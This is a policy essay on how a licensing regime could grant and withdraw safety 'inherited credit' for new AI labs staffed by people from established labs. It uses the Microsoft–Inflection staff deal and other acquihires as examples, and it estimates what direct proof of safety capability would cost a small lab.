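A lab can lose the basis for its inherited credit by growing, even if nobody resigns. Suppose 20 people from a careful source lab work at a new lab with 50 staff. They make up 40 percent of the staff, and each has to pass on the source lab's habits to 1.5 colleagues on average. If the lab grows to 500 and all 20 stay, they make up 4 percent, and each has 24 colleagues to teach.

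If the lab picked six employees at random to discuss a release, the chance that at least one came from the source lab would fall from about 96 percent with 50 staff to about 22 percent with 500. Labs don't choose attendees at random, but these figures give a rough idea of how often an ordinary group of employees would include someone who remembers how the source lab worked.

Growth needs its own trigger for review, because the source lab group's share of the staff can shrink without a vacancy or a change of ownership. The licensing body could reassess the inherited credit each time the staff doubled. For this lab, that would mean reviews at 100, 200 and 400 people, when the 20 from the source lab made up 20, 10 and 5 percent of the staff.

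However, the share of the whole company that came from the source lab is only a warning, so the examiner should also count these people in each part of the safety work. If 12 of these 20 people work in a testing team of 30, they make up 40 percent of those who run the tests, and the new lab should keep most of its credit for testing. But if none of the same lab's 200 engineers who decide whether to report a strange result came from the source lab, its credit for culture should be close to zero.

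### Why the lab's own record should take over

A lab's own releases are better evidence than its founders' past because they come from its current staff, tools and rules. The inherited record should therefore matter less with each release. In the earlier worked example, the examiner counted the source lab's record as four releases and the starting assumption as another four. After n releases by the new lab, the source lab's share of the evidence is 4/(8 + n). It starts at 50 percent, falls to 29 percent after six releases and reaches 10 percent after 32. At about that point the licensing body could drop the inherited record, since tracking it would take more effort than it was worth.

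Misconduct should end the credit much faster. If the lab hides a test result, the examiner shouldn't wait for the average to reflect it, because the founders' good record was supposed to make this unlikely.

Credit should also expire if the lab doesn't use it. American airlines lose their authority if they don't start flying within a year of being found fit to operate, or if they later stop for a year. An AI lab that spends a year without training or releasing anything should have to apply for its credit again, since its people have been away from the work and the dangers have probably changed.

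### Famous advisers and temporary staff

A lab could gain undeserved credit by appointing a famous safety researcher as an adviser with no power. The airline rules guard against this by counting advisers and consultants to management as key personnel, full-time or not, and requiring the application to describe each one's experience and responsibilities. An AI lab should also have to provide more than a title such as "strategic adviser". The examiner should ask how many hours the adviser works, which meetings they attend, and what happened the last time they disagreed with the chief executive. The lab should get no credit for an adviser who has never seen an unreleased model's test results or who can only make suggestions. xAI had a well-known safety adviser when it was founded, but it still released Grok 4 without a safety report.

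Another method is to hire experienced people shortly before applying and let them go after getting the licence. The signs are start dates bunched just before the application, short contracts, and bonuses that depend on approval. Some of the hires may not have moved house or given up other jobs.

The airline rule on replacing half the key personnel would catch this only if the replacements happened quickly. It counts changes over the past 12 months or since the last fitness review, whichever period is shorter. An airline with ten such people could replace four a year without ever reaching half, and eight of the original ten might be gone after two years. The government could still step in, because the list of events isn't exhaustive. An AI licensing body should avoid the problem by counting from the day it gave the credit.

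The examiner should also recount the testers before every major release. In the earlier example, a lab had four of the source lab's ten testers and a discount factor of 0.098. If two of the four left, the team score would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the factor to 0.049. The examiner wouldn't need to prove that the lab had planned the departures. Honest labs often lose people to better offers, and their credit should fall by the same amount.

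### Microsoft and Inflection

In the most extreme case, a large company hires a lab's leaders and most of its staff but leaves the legal company behind. Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, is the best example. Its *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (October 2023) described an in-house safety team that was independent of the product and technical teams and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. A licensing body would have had good reason to value such a team.

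Five months later, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* put at 70 employees. Microsoft agreed to pay $620 million to license Inflection's models and about $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, according to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) announced that two of the three co-founders were leaving, named a new chief executive and promised no immediate changes to Pi. It said the privacy and data policies would stay in place but didn't mention the safety team.

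Someone who looked only at the product, the policy and the company's name would have seen little difference. A rule that defines control by share ownership would not have flagged the deal either, because Microsoft never acquired Inflection. NAAG, the American association of state attorneys general, points out that Inflection remained legally independent.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. Microsoft had argued that individual employees chose to resign and accept its offers, and that hiring people is a normal part of a free labour market. But by hiring the team together, Microsoft got people with shared know-how and ways of working, which it couldn't have got by recruiting them one at a time.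 Some of them even had to provide technical support to Inflection for a transition period.

An AI licensing body could use the same reasoning to decide which company should get credit for a record. Most of the credit for Inflection's earlier work should have moved with the team to Microsoft's new AI division, and Inflection should have had to rebuild its record almost from nothing. But the CMA was examining competition, so its finding doesn't establish that the ability to test models for danger moved as well. An examiner would have had to ask both companies where each member of the safety team went.

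Inflection's later history supports starting again. Vibhu Mittal, who joined as technology chief, wrote in *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot* (2025) that the company had to build a new team on top of the old technology. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by late 2025 Inflection still hadn't published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, two months after the deal. This may not be a broken promise, because the company had moved from pursuing superintelligence to making practical business products (Tech Brew, *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, 2025). But by then, a licence based on the founders' plans would have covered a different business run by different people.

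Other labs have also lost their leaders and many of their staff. Adept's founders and about two-thirds of its employees left for Amazon in June 2024. Character.AI lost its leaders twice. Google hired its founders in a $2.7 billion deal in 2024, and Disney hired the next chief executive in September 2026, along with many of the technical staff, according to Siegler (2026) in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October and agreed to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million. In December it reached a deal to sell the rest to a little-known company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, according to Dent (2026) in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. If Character.AI had held a licence with inherited credit, none of that credit should have passed to Smirks and Pangs.

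Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported in January that American competition officials were starting to examine these deals. By March, the Federal Trade Commission's top antitrust official thought the deals appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig (2026), in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). An AI licensing body shouldn't rely on competition reviews to assess safety. The CMA let Microsoft's deal stand partly because Pi had few users, which has no bearing on whether the remaining staff could test a model safely.

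### Whether the credit is unfair to outsiders

Inherited credit would mostly benefit people who had worked at a handful of labs, and others would often miss out through no fault of their own. A professor who invented a widely used safety test has probably never had the power to stop a release. An engineer from the nuclear industry may have had similar power, but over reactors. A founder from a country with no frontier lab may have no record of either safety research or such power, and the examiner may struggle to check their references.

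The credit could also encourage newcomers to poach staff from established labs. The CMA found that developers already compete hard for skilled people and offer them large pay packages. Mittal recalls that applicants asked how many AI chips Inflection had before they would accept a job, so a small lab might be unable to hire the people who would earn it credit, even if it offered high pay. Poaching can also leave the public worse off, because a tester who moves leaves a gap in the old lab's routines without bringing those routines to the new one.

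Labs run by former colleagues may also share blind spots. If every licensed lab learned to test models at the same three companies, they could all miss a flaw in those companies' methods, and an outsider might be the first to notice it.

These are good reasons to keep the credit small, but any applicant can also show its capability directly. A lab without famous alumni can run its release process in front of an examiner and catch a planted fault. It can also write a decent policy without insiders by adapting METR's template or the leading labs' published frameworks. A copied policy is little evidence that the staff can follow it, so the assessment would still depend on the drills.

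The FAA similarly makes exceptions for people who gained comparable experience elsewhere, but not for those who lack the required pilot's or mechanic's certificate.

### What direct proof would cost a small lab

The right to prove its own safety capability is of little use to a lab that can't afford the examination. Suppose a lab has 30 staff and spends $40 million a year. These figures are invented because no AI regulator has run such an examination.

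| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three drills | Six people for two weeks each time, at $10,000 per person per week | $360,000 |
| Outside testing | Four firms at $250,000 each | $1,000,000 |
| Head of security and release inspector | Two extra full-time posts at $500,000 a year | $1,000,000 |
| Total | | $2,360,000 |

This is about 6 percent of the small lab's yearly spending, but it would be about 0.2 percent for a lab that spends $1 billion a year.

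Delay could cost far more. If the examination took six months and the lab couldn't train or release its model in the meantime, it would spend $20 million just to stay open. A deadline of 60 working days, like the one for British banks, would reduce that to about $9 million. The licensing body could also lend small labs its test environments and pay for their outside testers, but a fast decision would probably be worth more to them than either.

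The same figures give a rough limit on how unfair the credit would be. If the strongest possible record spared this lab one two-week drill, the lab would save at most about $1.5 million in running costs. That is enough of an advantage that some labs might pay an experienced tester more to get it. But if a lab couldn't get a licence at all without alumni, hiring them would be worth almost any price.
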